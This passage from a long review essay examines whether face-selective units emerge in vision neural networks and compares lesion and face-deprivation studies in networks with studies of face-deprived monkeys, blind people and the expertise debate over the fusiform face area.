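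The worst affected were several breeds of dog, along with objects often pictured with people, such as seat belts and cradles. The other lesions had different effects:

| Units removed | Categories that suffered most |
|---|---|
| Face-selective | dog breeds; objects pictured with people |
| Body-selective | animals; clothing |
| Scene-selective | some kinds of place; large objects |
| Word-selective | insects; padlocks, wallets and dust jackets |

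When Prince and colleagues removed the same number of randomly chosen units as a control, no particular categories stood out as badly affected. This makes it unlikely that accuracy on dog breeds fell only because the breeds are hard to tell apart, in which case almost any damage would push the right breed out of the top five.

The more strongly a category had activated a group of units before the lesion, the more the network's accuracy on that category tended to fall afterwards. The average correlation was −0.57, which accounts for about a third of the variation between categories. Part of this link is built into the network, because zeroing a unit that was already inactive changes nothing. Still, the face-selective units in different layers do seem to work together. When the researchers silenced only those in the first five layers, units in the sixth responded much less to faces, relative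 to other pictures.

In a plain-language account of the study, Prince and colleagues say that recognizing dog breeds relies heavily on facial features, which may explain why units that prefer human faces matter so much for dogs. ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds, and a network trained to separate every picture from every other has to find something that distinguishes one dog's head from another. The greyscale localizer contains no animals, so a unit could respond to dogs' faces almost as strongly as to people's and still count as face-selective.

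Other recordings partly support the idea that these units respond to heads and animals more broadly. Janini and Cichy found that face-selective units in their networks responded more to animals, and to animal faces, than to objects. The preference for animals persisted even when the images were unrecognisable texforms. However, Dipani and Ratan Murty found that face-selective units in ten networks distinguished human faces from animal faces more sharply than the FFA does. The units therefore seem to respond most to human faces but not only to them, and a weaker response to a dog may still help to identify its breed.

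Recognition of seat belts and cradles probably got worse for a different reason. Photographs of them often include a person, so the readout can use signs of a face as evidence for the object. In that case the units do detect something about people, but the network uses that information to identify the nearby object.

These lesions show what the units contribute to naming ImageNet categories, but not whether the network needs them to recognise individual people. ImageNet has no categories for individual faces, and Prince and colleagues did not test the damaged network on telling people apart.

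### How common the units are

Face-selective units also appear in networks other than AlexNet. Janini and Cichy examined eight ResNet-50 networks, each trained on ImageNet with a different label-free method. On average, 3.6% of the units in the final stage responded more to faces than to either objects or scenes. In all eight networks, the average response of these units was also higher for faces on both of the other localizer sets, though some individual units might not have shown this preference.

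Dipani and Ratan Murty covered the widest range of networks. Their results describe two trained networks in detail and 34 others, though their methods section gives a total of 35. They found units selective for faces, bodies and scenes in every network at the strict threshold of t > 7, and the average preference held on new pictures. The networks differed in size, training pictures and training task, and included both convolutional networks and vision transformers. One of the transformers learned by matching pictures to text. Because text can mention people and faces, that network is weaker evidence that face-selective units can form without language.

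For each network, Dipani and Ratan Murty reported on the layer whose face-selective units best matched the FFA, so their result shows that every network had such units in at least one layer, not necessarily in every layer. When they used a second localizer, made from frames of colour videos, they found a very different set of units in the same layers. The evidence that trained networks contain face-selective units is therefore much stronger than the evidence about which units they are.

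In *Testing the Possible Origins of Category Selectivity in the Brain with DNN*, Zheng, Khosla and Kanwisher (2024) trained networks without labels on Ecoset, an image collection meant to reflect what people encounter in daily life. They used a statistical method to find the main patterns of response across the whole network, rather than choosing individual units. One pattern was selective for faces, another for places and a third for food. The strength of the face pattern for each picture correlated at 0.5 with people's ratings of how prominent faces were in it.

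The patterns for faces and places largely remained when the same group trained the network on greyscale pictures, but the one for food did not. When the group trained it on objects cut out from their backgrounds, none of the three patterns developed robustly, even though the network was about as good at categorising pictures. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the full scene may be crucial. Another possibility is that removing the background also removed many people who happened to be in the pictures, leaving fewer faces to learn from.

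A further Ecoset network, this time an AlexNet trained to recognise objects, comes from van Dyck and Dobs (2025), in *Deep Neural Networks Provide Insights into Distinct and Shared Selectivity for Faces*. Up to about 12% of the units in a layer were face-selective. This does not mean that Ecoset produces three times as many face-selective units as ImageNet, because the studies used different networks and different rules:

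| Study | Networks | Rule for a face-selective unit | Units found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janini and Cichy | eight ResNet-50s, no labels | faces above objects and scenes, P < 0.001 for each | 3.6% of the final stage |
| van Dyck and Dobs | AlexNet, trained to recognise objects | faces above five other categories, P < 0.05 after correction for the number of tests | up to about 12% of a layer |
| Dipani and Ratan Murty | 35 or 36 networks of many kinds | faces above five other categories, t > 7 for each | some in every network |

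### Units for both faces and bodies

The usual definition of a face-selective unit leaves out units that respond strongly to faces and about equally strongly to bodies. Van Dyck and Dobs looked for these separately, calling a unit mixed-selective if faces and bodies each drew a stronger response than everything else. Up to about 2% of the units in a layer were mixed-selective, similar to the share that were body-selective.

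On new pictures, the three kinds of unit lay along a continuum from strong face preference to strong body preference, rather than in clearly separate groups. A localizer that assigns each unit to a single class can therefore make the boundary look sharper than it is.

The mixed units also carried detailed information about both faces and bodies. Van Dyck and Dobs trained readouts to identify 100 people from their faces and to distinguish six body parts, using equal numbers of each kind of unit. In the middle and later layers, readouts from face-selective and mixed units identified people more accurately than those from body-selective or non-selective units. For body parts, readouts from body-selective and mixed units were more accurate than the others in the middle layers. Van Dyck and Dobs did not test the network with the mixed units removed, so it remains unclear whether the network depends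 on them.

The lesions by Prince and colleagues also point to an overlap between faces and bodies. *Individual variation in the functional lateralization of human ventral temporal cortex* (2025) notes that the categories most impaired by removing body-selective units were also badly impaired by removing face-selective ones. One likely reason is that faces and bodies usually appear together in photographs. Training a network to match different crops of the same picture would strengthen the link, although none of these studies tested that explanation directly.

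### The faces in ImageNet

Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) counted the human faces in ImageNet in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*. They ran an automatic face detector over the full collection, including its test pictures, and paid online workers to correct the results. They found 562,626 faces, with at least one in 243,198 of the 1,431,093 pictures (17%).

The faces are spread unevenly across the 1,000 categories. Only three categories are kinds of people: baseball players, bridegrooms and scuba divers. But in 106 categories, more than half of the pictures contain a face.

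| Type of category | Pictures with a human face |
|---|---|
| Clothing | 58.9% |
| Musical instruments | 47.6% |
| Wheeled vehicles | 35.3% |
| Insects | 1.8% |
| Birds | 1.7% |

These figures leave out the faces of dogs and other animals, which could also help to shape the units.

Faces are thus far more common in ImageNet than any labeled category. The standard Barlow Twins procedure uses batches of 2,048 pictures. About 350 of these would contain a human face, and about two would come from a typical category. Random cropping removes some of the faces, but a property shared by hundreds of pictures in every batch should be much easier to learn than one shared by two. The procedure also goes through the collection 1,000 times, so the network processes photographs that include a face roughly 200 million times. Face-selective units might therefore develop because faces look distinctive, as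 Prince and colleagues infer, or largely because faces are so frequent. Recordings from networks trained on ordinary ImageNet cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Networks hardly seem to need faces to name objects. When Yang and colleagues blurred the faces in pictures and trained a range of networks on them, average top-5 accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. This is compatible with the large losses after the lesions, because a network trained on blurred faces can learn to rely on other clues from the start, which is not possible for a network that loses its face-selective units after training.

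Le and colleagues had already retrained their network after using a face detector to remove the video frames with faces. The accuracy of the best unit dropped from 81.7% to 72.5%, slightly below that of the best single patch.

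## Networks, monkeys and blind people without visual experience of faces

Le and colleagues relied on an automatic detector to remove faces from their video frames, and detectors miss some faces. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, added human checks. They ran a face detector over ImageNet, then had two people judge the pictures separately, and removed a picture if either person saw a human or other primate face in it. Partial and upside-down faces counted, as did cartoons, artworks and objects with human-like faces. They then dropped every category with fewer than 640 pictures left, about half the usual number. This left 662,619 of the 1,281,167 training pictures and 736 of the 1,000 categories.

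This procedure removed much more than faces. Xu and colleagues discarded 48% of ImageNet's pictures, although Yang and colleagues found human faces in only 17%. But Xu and colleagues' criteria did not exclude the faces of other animals. A dog looking into the camera, for example, has two dark eyes above a dark nose. So although the network had almost no human faces to learn from, it probably had plenty of other things arranged like a face.

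### What the deprived network could still do

Xu and colleagues trained an AlexNet from random weights to classify images into the 736 categories. Its top-1 accuracy was 57.3%, close to that of the standard AlexNet they used for comparison.

To test face detection, they replaced the fully connected layers of each network with a new two-layer classifier, which sorted pictures into 204 object categories and one category of faces. They trained the classifier on 70 labelled pictures per category, then tested it on the other 930 of their 1,000 face pictures. It recognised 86.5% of these as faces with the deprived network and 93.9% with the normal network. Random guessing would be right about 0.5% of the time.

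Xu and colleagues conclude that the deprived network had no significant deficit on this task. But it missed 13.5% of the faces, more than twice the normal network's 6.1%. As they describe it, the test also measures only how many faces the classifier recognised, not how many objects it mistook for faces.

A larger problem is that the classifier had learned from labelled faces, even though the network beneath it had not. The classifier was also not a simple readout, since its first layer connected 43,264 inputs to 4,096 units with about 177 million weights. The high score shows that the network's responses contained enough information for a powerful classifier to pick out faces. That is a modest result, since Baek and colleagues could train a readout to detect faces from the responses of an untrained network.

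The same caution applies to a test of telling people apart, because for both networks the classifier learned from 33,250 labelled face pictures, 250 of each of 133 people. It then identified the same people in 50 new pictures each. It was right 69.3% of the time with the deprived network and 65.9% with the normal one, a small but statistically significant difference. Xu and colleagues suggest that the normal network responds similarly to all faces, which helps to separate them from objects but makes individuals harder to distinguish. Object-trained networks generally identify people much less well than networks trained for that purpose.

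Both patterns also appeared in ResNet-18, an 18-layer network with shortcut connections. The version trained without faces recognised 92.9% of faces, compared with 96.0% for the normal version, and correctly identified 65.3% of individuals, compared with 59.8%.

The normal networks were pretrained on about twice as many pictures and 264 more categories than the networks deprived of faces, so some of the differences could come from the smaller training set rather than the missing faces. A network trained on an equally reduced set that still contained faces would separate the two explanations, but Xu and colleagues do not report one.

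### Two weak filters out of 256

The group also looked for face selectivity in the network without using a classifier. They counted each filter in the last convolutional layer as one unit, averaging its response over all positions. A filter counted as face-selective if its average response to faces was significantly higher than to whichever of the 204 object categories drew the next-highest response.

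| | Normal AlexNet | Face-deprived AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Face-selective filters, out of 256 | 4 | 2 |
| Response to faces divided by response to the runner-up, on average | 3.63 | 1.29 |
| Range of that ratio | 1.43 to 6.66 | 1.22 to 1.36 |
| Breadth of response, on average | 0.25 | 0.71 |

The breadth measure is

$$S = \frac{\left(\sum_i r_i / n\right)^2}{\sum_i r_i^2 / n}$$

where $r_i$ is the filter's average response to category $i$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $n$ is the number of categories. A filter that responded equally to everything would score 1, and one that responded to a single category out of 205 would score 1/205, or about 0.005. At 0.71, the deprived network's filters responded to a great many things besides faces.

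On the usual selectivity index, a ratio of 1.29 corresponds to 0.13 and a ratio of 3.63 to 0.57. Both filters in the deprived network fall well below the traditional cut-off of one third. This comparison is strict because it sets faces against the highest-scoring of 204 object categories, and the filters would score higher against the average object.

Yet a significant lead over the runner-up is weak evidence that a filter has much to do with faces, since every filter has to respond most strongly to something. If the 256 filters spread their preferences evenly over the 205 categories, each category would come first for an average of 1.25 filters, which is not much below the two found for faces. Requiring a significant lead should lower the expected number, but Xu and colleagues do not report how many filters passed the same test for other categories, so it is unclear whether more filters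 passed for faces than for, say, a typical kind of tool.

Five more networks, trained from different random weights, each had one or two face-selective filters. This shows that the first result was not a fluke, but it is weaker evidence about faces in particular. If the filters' preferences were spread evenly across categories, any given category would come first for at least one filter in about 71% of networks, and in all six networks about one time in eight.

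Better evidence for a real preference is that the filters also responded significantly more to new pictures of faces than to new pictures of tools, both from a standard brain-imaging localizer. Candidate units in untrained networks failed broader tests of this kind. The glossary of *Social Origins of Cortical Face Areas* (2018) reserves "face selective" for a stronger response to faces than to any other visual category, and uses "face preference" for a stronger response to faces than to only some other categories. The localizer compared faces only with tools, so by these definitions it confirmed a face preference.

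Xu and colleagues think that a network trained on many kinds of object learns such varied features that some happen to suit faces. For instance, a filter that responds to dark round spots on a lighter surface might be useful for recognizing buttons, sockets or dogs' eyes, and would also respond to a human face. This would explain a slight preference for faces without any face-specific prior. It also fits Baek and colleagues' finding of fewer face-selective units after training without faces than after ordinary training.

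### Upside-down faces and bowling pins

The normal network's top two face filters responded less to 20 faces when the faces were upside down. The deprived network's two filters showed no significant drop. People have more trouble recognizing inverted faces than upright ones, which psychologists often take as a sign that people process upright faces in a special way, as wholes.

In another test, Xu and colleagues compared the pattern of responses across all 256 filters to 80 faces and 80 bowling pins, a category that neither network had learned to classify. In the deprived network, responses to different faces were less similar to one another, and more similar to responses to bowling pins, than in the normal network. They conclude that the deprived network processed faces like objects, and that experience changes both how a network processes faces and how strongly it responds to them.

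The evidence for such a change in kind is fairly weak. A filter that only slightly prefers faces has little preference to lose when a face is inverted, and one type of object can't represent objects in general. Brain recordings of people watching videos gave some further support. The face filters' responses to the same videos explained more of the variance in FFA activity when the network had learned from faces, but only by 2.3 percentage points. The gain was 0.4 points in the occipital face area, which is further back and is thought to deal more with parts of faces.

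### Networks that learn from brain responses

Khosla and Wehbe (2026), in *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, also removed faces from the training of their networks, but they trained each network to predict activity in one region of the human brain, such as the FFA, rather than to name objects. The brain data came from four people who had each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs during fMRI. Each network started with random weights, and training reduced the error in its predictions for each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue.

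To find out what drove each modelled voxel, Khosla and Wehbe gave the network new pictures in which labels marked the object that each pixel belonged to. They took the areas that produced the strongest responses and measured how well these matched the labelled areas:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{area in both}}{\text{area in either}}$$

The labels had no category for faces, so "head" was the closest one. In the FFA network, "head" had the highest median overlap of any label, about 0.13. Networks with the same design but random weights instead matched labels like "sky", "grass" and "road".

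Khosla and Wehbe then retrained the FFA network without any picture labelled as containing a person. The median overlap with heads fell to about 0.08, but heads were still the best match by far. The number of voxels that counted as head detectors fell only from 2,192 to 1,935. The selectivity also remained when they removed pictures of animals, so dogs' faces cannot explain it.

How much selectivity survived depends on the measure. The number of head detectors fell by 12%, while the median overlap fell by more than a third. A voxel needed an overlap of only 0.04 to count as a detector, so one that dropped from 0.13 to 0.05 would still have qualified. Still, the deprived network predicted the FFA's responses to photographs of people slightly better than the FFA's responses to other photographs, although it had never been trained on photographs with people in them.

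This is a much stronger result than Xu and colleagues obtained, but the networks had indirect access to experience of faces. A simplified version of the prediction for one voxel is

$$\hat r(x) = w \cdot f(x)$$

where $f(x)$ is a list of visual features in picture $x$ and $w$ gives the weight of each feature for that voxel. Suppose the FFA responds a little more to a plate with two tomatoes on it than to a fence. From many such differences, the network can work out that round shapes inside a larger round shape have a high weight. When it later receives a picture of a face, which has more of these features than any plate, it predicts a very strong response.

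The network has then recovered weights that already exist in the FFA of adults who had seen faces all their lives. Training on pictures alone provides no such target, and there is no reason to expect an object-trained network to give round shapes inside round shapes a special role unless they help it name objects. Khosla and Wehbe acknowledge that their training signal came from brains with experience of faces.

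Their experiment therefore can't show whether face selectivity develops without faces. It does show that the fully developed FFA's responses to ordinary objects contain enough information to predict its preference for faces. That would be hard to explain if the region ran a separate face detector that ignored everything else. Khosla and Wehbe suggest that it acts more like a set of general filters that faces match best. When they searched for the image that would most excite a voxel in the deprived network, they got concentric circles.

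### Monkeys raised without faces

Experimenters can test whether face selectivity needs experience by hiding faces from infant monkeys from birth. Sugita (2008), in *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, raised monkeys this way for 6 to 24 months. Before the monkeys saw their first real face, they preferred human and monkey faces in photographs and could tell apart individual faces of both species. Sugita then let them see either human or monkey faces for a month, after which they selectively discriminated faces of the species they had seen.

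Many researchers took this as evidence of an inborn ability. McKone, Crookes and Kanwisher (2008) counted the monkey results among the findings that overturned the view that face recognition depends mainly on experience. *Face processing in animal models* likewise describes an innate response to faces, which exposure then narrows to familiar species.

Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) dispute that reading in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*. They point out that Sugita's deprived monkeys looked more often at faces than at objects on average, but that the difference was not statistically significant. By their account, the deprived monkeys' ability to tell faces apart was not significant either, whereas both results were significant in normally raised monkeys. A non-significant result in a small group of animals does not prove that the preference was absent, but it is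 weak evidence for an innate ability.

Arcaro and colleagues raised three rhesus macaques by hand while wearing welders' masks. The monkeys could hear and smell other monkeys, and staff played with them several times a day, so general neglect is an unlikely cause of any deficit. All three later settled normally into social groups. They saw faces only in pictures shown during testing, which took at most two hours a week and mostly involved other things.

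By 200 days of age, four normally raised monkeys had robust face patches in the superior temporal sulcus, a groove along the side of the brain. The deprived monkeys had weak, variable or no significant face selectivity there or anywhere else. To check whether a faint pattern remained, Arcaro and colleagues compared each monkey's maps across scanning sessions. After they excluded voxels that preferred objects, the correlation between sessions was 0.72 in the normal monkeys and 0.02 in the deprived ones, so the little face selectivity the deprived monkeys showed was in different places each time.

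The deficit was confined to faces. The deprived monkeys developed areas for bodies and scenes in the usual places, and their maps of the visual field were normal. They also responded strongly to hands, with an average of 311 hand-selective voxels compared with 202 in the normal monkeys. Hands were probably the most interesting moving things they saw every day.

In 19 pictures that showed both faces and hands, all four normal monkeys looked more at the faces, while all three monkeys raised without seeing faces looked more at the hands. The normal monkeys preferred looking at faces well before their face patches formed. Arcaro and colleagues therefore propose that infants learn to look at whatever matters in their surroundings, and that repeated looking then shapes the cortex. On this account, infants look directly at faces, so face patches form in the parts of the cortex that represent the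 centre of the visual field.

Three monkeys is a very small sample, although each showed the same pattern over many sessions. The experiment also can't rule out that the monkeys were born with a rudimentary face system that withered from lack of use. Arcaro and colleagues acknowledge this objection, but reply that nobody has found face-selective areas at birth, and that an innate bias which disappears without experience is hard to tell apart from learning. Livingstone, Vincent and colleagues (2017) support the first point in *Development of the macaque face-patch system*. They scanned normally raised macaques from the age of one month and found that face patches emerged over the first year, although some organisation was already present at one month. But an inborn bias could be too weak for fMRI to detect and still guide development in an animal that sees faces.

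The species of macaque may matter too. Sugita's monkeys were Japanese macaques, and *Face processing in animal models* describes differences in how Japanese and rhesus macaques respond to the faces of other species.

Seeing faces later changes the cortex but only partly reverses the effects of early deprivation. In *The role of early visual experience on facial expression and identity tuning*, Sharma and Livingstone (2025) studied three monkeys that had lived with faces for two, three or five years after the deprivation ended. Two still preferred to look at hands, but the one with five years of exposure no longer did. Neurons in all three responded to a mixture of faces and hands, and were not significantly tuned to the identity or expression of 18 monkeys in photographs. In another summary of such animals, Sharma and co-workers report more positively that they did acquire face selectivity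 after exposure, though with the same lasting deficits.

### The networks and the monkeys side by side

| | Face-deprived AlexNet | Face-deprived monkeys |
|---|---|---|
| Face selectivity | one or two weakly selective filters per network | weak, variable or absent in fMRI |
| Other categories | named objects about as well as the normal network | normal areas for bodies and scenes, strong responses to hands |
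| Detecting or preferring faces | 86.5% of faces recognised, after a classifier learned from labelled faces | looked more at hands (Arcaro and colleagues); preferred faces, though perhaps not significantly (Sugita) |
| Telling individuals apart | slightly better than the normal network, after a classifier learned from labelled faces | reported by Sugita; no significant identity tuning in neurons years later (Sharma and Livingstone) |

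Xu and colleagues see their network as broadly in line with the monkeys, since both retained some rudiments of face processing. The networks had face-selective filters, while the monkeys had no normal face patches. Both results could hold, because fMRI averages over a great many cells, and a monkey's brain could contain scattered face-selective cells without having a face patch. Suppose 1% of the cells in a voxel responded 29% more strongly to faces, like the filters in the deprived network, and the rest had no preference. The voxel as a whole would respond only about 0.3% more strongly to faces, which fMRI would almost certainly not detect.

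The results from networks and monkeys are therefore more alike than the terms "face module" and "no face patches" suggest. In both, general visual experience was enough for selectivity or skill for other things to develop, but strong face selectivity appeared only after experience with faces. The rearing study is better evidence for this because its control monkeys differed from the others mainly in having seen faces, whereas the normal AlexNet was also trained on many more pictures.

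The results for individual identity are harder to reconcile, because the deprived network seemed to do better than normal and the deprived monkeys' neurons did much worse. But the tests were not equivalent. The network test used a classifier with millions of weights, which can extract small differences between faces from tens of thousands of units, and it had hundreds of labelled pictures of each person. Sharma and Livingstone tried to read identity across changes of expression from the neurons they recorded, with two expressions for each of 18 monkeys.

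Xu and colleagues also did nothing comparable to letting the monkeys see faces after the deprivation. They added a classifier but left the deprived network's filters unchanged. Continuing to train the whole network on ordinary photographs would show whether its filters become like those of a normal network, or whether early training without faces limits them, as early deprivation seems to limit the monkeys' cortex.

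### People who grew up blind

Studies have reported face-related responses in the visual cortex of people blind from birth, which are hard to reconcile with the idea that such responses depend on visual experience. But blind people still have other experience of faces. They can touch their own and other people's, and they hear voices and learn what faces are for. The responses show that the visual cortex can take part in processing faces without input from the eyes, but not that it contains an inborn picture of a face.

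One possible explanation is that a region's connections with the rest of the brain help determine what it responds to. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* describes both preserved organisation and changes caused by blindness. Some evidence indicates that blind people's connections resemble those of sighted people more in higher visual areas than in early ones, although other findings don't fit this simple gradient. If the region that becomes the FFA is already connected to regions that process social information, it might become involved in processing faces through touch or hearing. A vision network has no such regions, so researchers can't use it to test this idea unless they add them.

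The monkey results do not directly contradict the findings in blind people, because the two kinds of study measure different things. Arcaro and colleagues tested responses to pictures. Their monkeys might have had normal connections between the superior temporal sulcus and other regions but no cells tuned to the look of a face.

People who gain sight late provide a closer comparison, since researchers can show them faces. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* describes children born blind who could see after cataract surgery but had lasting difficulty recognizing faces. But these children had missed all early vision, not only faces. The paper proposes that their difficulty comes from skipping the blurred vision newborns start with, which may encourage the brain to combine information over large areas. Children who gain sight later start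 with much sharper vision.

*A Lack of Experience-Dependent Plasticity After More Than a Decade* describes M. M., whose case bears on whether an existing face system can deteriorate. M. M. could see until age 3, was then blind until 46, and regained sight in one eye in 2000. More than a decade later, M. M. still had trouble with faces and objects, and scans showed little or no selectivity for faces, bodies, scenes or objects in the visual areas where it normally appears.

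Since infants already show face-selective responses, M. M. had probably developed some face selectivity before going blind and then lost it. This makes it more plausible that the deprived monkeys also lost a face system they were born with. But M. M. spent 43 years without sight and lost selectivity for every category tested, while the monkeys could see throughout and lacked selectivity only for faces. A single case of such long and general deprivation is weak evidence that an inborn face system disappeared from otherwise healthy visual cortex in less than a year.

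## How networks divide face and object processing

A network can contain face-selective units and still use mostly the same filters for faces and objects. The face-selective units might also help it recognise dogs and seat belts, as the lesions by Prince and colleagues suggest, and the rest of the network might contribute just as much to recognising people. To find out whether faces and objects depend on separate filters, researchers have to train a network on both, then disable some of its filters and test which abilities it loses. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) did this in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*.

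### One network for two tasks

Dobs and colleagues trained two VGG16 networks, one to identify people from their faces and the other to name objects. They then used a readout to test each network on both tasks.

| Network trained on | Identifying people | Naming objects |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 82.2% | 17.3% |
| Objects | 29.3% | 74.1% |

On both face and object recognition, the network trained for the task scored more than 50 percentage points higher than the network trained for the other task. Features that distinguish kinds of objects apparently work poorly for telling people apart, and vice versa.

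A third network learned both tasks at once. Michalowski (2022), in *An optimized solution for face recognition*, reports that the network's training pictures covered more than 1,700 people and hundreds of kinds of object. Each person was a separate category, like bike or pen. The network had no separate branch for faces, and nobody marked which pictures showed faces. Yet it did nearly as well on each task as the network trained for that task alone.

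There are two ways it could have managed this. Training might have found a richer set of features that serve both tasks, or it might have divided the filters between them. Dobs and colleagues used lesions to tell these apart:

1. Within a layer, they ranked the filters by how much each one mattered for identifying people, and ranked them again by how much each one mattered for naming objects.
2. They silenced the top 20% of the face ranking and measured performance on both tasks.
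3. Starting again from the intact network, they silenced the top 20% of the object ranking and measured both tasks again.

Silencing the top face filters hurt face identification much more than object naming, and silencing the top object filters did the opposite. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. Both results are needed as evidence of specialised filters. The first alone could mean only that identifying people is the more fragile task, which almost any damage would hurt more, but fragility can't explain why silencing the object filters hurt object naming more.

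Dobs and colleagues ranked these filters by how much the network's performance dropped without them, not by how strongly they responded, so the filters are not necessarily face-selective in the sense used in localizer studies. A filter could respond equally to faces and clocks and still matter mainly for telling people apart.

### The segregation index

To compare layers and tasks, Dobs and colleagues summarised the lesions in a single number. If $D_{\text{own}}$ is the proportional drop on the task used to rank the filters, and $D_{\text{other}}$ is the drop on the other task, then for one lesion

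$$\text{segregation index} = \frac{D_{\text{own}} - D_{\text{other}}}{D_{\text{own}} + D_{\text{other}}}$$

Suppose silencing the top face filters reduces performance by 60% on faces and 10% on objects. The index is (60 − 10) / (60 + 10) = 0.71. Equal losses give 0, and a lesion that doesn't affect performance on the other task gives 1. The formula has the same form as the selectivity index for neurons, with losses in place of responses.

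The index was low in the early layers and rose to 0.75 late in the network. The network therefore seems to process faces and objects together in its early layers and separately in later ones, much as researchers think the visual cortex does.

Dobs and colleagues also trained networks on food and on cars, and ran a control with a random division into two tasks. The last column below shows the ratio of losses in a single lesion that would produce each index.

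| Tasks | Segregation index | Equivalent ratio of losses |
|---|---|---|
| Faces and objects | 0.75 | 7 to 1 |
| Food and objects | 0.80 | 9 to 1 |
| Cars and objects | 0.56 | 3.5 to 1 |
| Random division | 0.01 | 1.02 to 1 |

The control shows that the method doesn't produce segregation by itself. This matters because the procedure looks somewhat circular, since filters chosen for their importance to one task are bound to be important to that task. But if two tasks rely on the same features, the same filters will rank highest for both, and the index will be close to zero, as it was for the random division.

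The face filters can contribute to object recognition even when the index is high. If a filter's importance for faces were unrelated to its importance for objects, the top 20% for faces would be a typical 20% for objects, and removing them would impair face recognition more than object recognition. The index would then be well above zero even though training had done nothing to separate the two tasks. An index of 0.75 shows that the tasks depend largely on different filters, which is what segregation means here, but not that training actively separated them.

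The index also does not measure the size of the damage. Losses of 6% and 1% would score the same 0.71 as losses of 60% and 10%, so a high value means little unless the lesion substantially impairs the network.

### What the network had to go on

In Michalowski's article, Kanwisher, who worked on the study, says, "We didn't build anything face-ish into our network". This is true of the design, but about half the training images were faces, compared with the 17% of ImageNet pictures that happen to include one, and the researchers trained the network to identify the people in them. Dobs and colleagues acknowledge both points. Training a network to recognise people counts as a face-specific prior, even if no part of the network is reserved for that task.

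The experiment therefore tests something different from the recordings in self-supervised networks. It shows that a network trained to recognise both people and objects will separate face and object processing without a built-in face module, but it leaves open whether a network would learn to treat faces as a special category without being trained on a face task.

In the same article, Kanwisher also uses the result to explain why brains have a separate face system, arguing that an optimised solution separates face and object processing. That is plausible, but training only finds a solution that works well, and what works well depends on the mix of tasks. If the network were trained on far fewer faces, or only had to detect them, the best use of its filters could be quite different.

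### Why object networks score 29% in one study and 69% in another

The figure of 29.3% seems to conflict with the result for Xu and colleagues' face-deprived AlexNet, which identified people with 69.3% accuracy although it had hardly seen a human face. It would be odd if a network trained with almost no faces had learned more about them than an ordinary object network.

The difference almost certainly comes from the tests. The normal AlexNet that Xu and colleagues used for comparison also scored highly, at 65.9%. It had much the same kind of training as the object network of Dobs and colleagues, a VGG16, which is usually the better design. Yet the AlexNet scored more than 35 points higher, even though neither network was deprived of faces.

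The two groups used different readouts, different numbers of people and different numbers of pictures per person, and each of these can change the score substantially. The large classifier that Xu and colleagues added had enough weights and labelled pictures to learn much about faces from scratch, while a simpler readout has to rely on distinctions that the network already makes. The task also gets easier with more pictures per person and harder with more people to choose from.

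The percentages can therefore be compared within each study but not between the two. In the study by Dobs and colleagues, face training made a difference of 53 points. Xu and colleagues didn't include a face-trained network, so we can't tell from their 69.3% how much better the same readout could have done with features learned for face recognition.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*, conclude that general object recognition is a sufficient basis for face processing, including recognizing individuals, and that this supports theories without a dedicated face system. They retrained only the last layer of five object-trained networks. All five could then separate new pictures of faces from new pictures of objects with more than 97% accuracy. In another experiment, the last layer learned to identify 1,000 people.

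However, the retrained last layer is a readout that learned from labelled faces. The study confirms that object-trained networks carry information about faces, which even a score of 29.3% can indicate, but it gives less evidence about whether those networks had begun to treat faces differently from other things.

Zhao and colleagues looked for specialised units and found that the responses of 10–20% of units tracked correct answers about faces, 20–30% tracked correct answers about objects and fewer than 10% tracked both. They recorded these responses at the input to the last layer, and they had left the layers that produce them unchanged during the retraining. The retraining could therefore change how much weight the last layer gives these units, but not how they respond to a picture. Any preference for faces must have existed before the retraining, although Zhao and colleagues describe the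 groups as developing during it. At the cut-off of P < 0.05, about 5% of units would also pass by chance if the researchers made no correction for the number of tests.

The first set of networks was also probably trained on images that included faces. Zhao and colleagues reason that ImageNet's faces are blurred, but the blurred version dates from 2021, and the standard weights for most of these networks are older. Their second experiment is more convincing because eight research assistants removed the people from a smaller collection, Caltech-256. The group then trained the networks with and without the remaining animal pictures. Leaving out the animals changed average accuracy at separating faces from objects by only about 3 points, so the readout did not depend on features learned from animal faces.

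### Faces or expertise?

The poor transfer between face and object networks bears on an old dispute about the FFA. Kanwisher and others hold that it is specialised for faces. Supporters of the expertise hypothesis argue that it is specialised for telling apart things that look much alike, and that it responds most strongly to faces because most people are best at distinguishing those. On that view, someone who has spent years learning to distinguish cars should use the same region for cars.

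Kanwisher, Gupta and Dobs (2023), in *CNNs reveal the computational implausibility of the expertise hypothesis*, used neural networks to test the idea that the brain's face system is suited to fine distinctions in general. If that were true, a network trained on faces should be a better starting point for learning expert discrimination than one trained to sort objects into ordinary categories. They found that the object-trained networks were the better starting point. The brain's face region would therefore be less suited to expert car recognition than a system for general object recognition.

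Supporters of the expertise hypothesis rely on brain scans of experts and simulations with smaller networks, both published before this argument. Gauthier (2017) sets out the brain-scan evidence in *The Quest for the FFA led to the Expertise Account of its Specialization*, a reply to an earlier article by Kanwisher. Gauthier explains that the hypothesis applies to telling apart individual objects that share the same arrangement of parts, as faces do, and does not predict that every skill will engage the FFA. Experts in letters or musical notation use other areas, which fits the hypothesis because those skills are different.

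The best-known scans are from a 2000 study of car and bird experts. Gauthier says Kanwisher helped to design the study but chose not to be named as an author. Each participant's FFA responded at least twice as strongly to faces as to objects, but it also responded more to cars than to birds in car experts, and the reverse in bird experts. Gauthier and co-workers later pooled the studies of car expertise then available and found an average correlation of 0.54 (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 0.65) between a person's skill with cars and the relative strength of the FFA's response to them. In a further study, the correlation was still 0.44 when they looked only at face-selective voxels in a 25 mm² area at the centre of the FFA.

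A correlation of 0.54 accounts for about 29% of the variation between people, which is a substantial effect. It shows that people with more car expertise tend to have a stronger response to cars relative to other objects. It doesn't show that the response to cars comes close to the response to faces, and in the 2000 study the response to faces was still much larger than the response to objects in every participant. The FFA could be mainly a face region and also respond somewhat more to cars in people who know them well.

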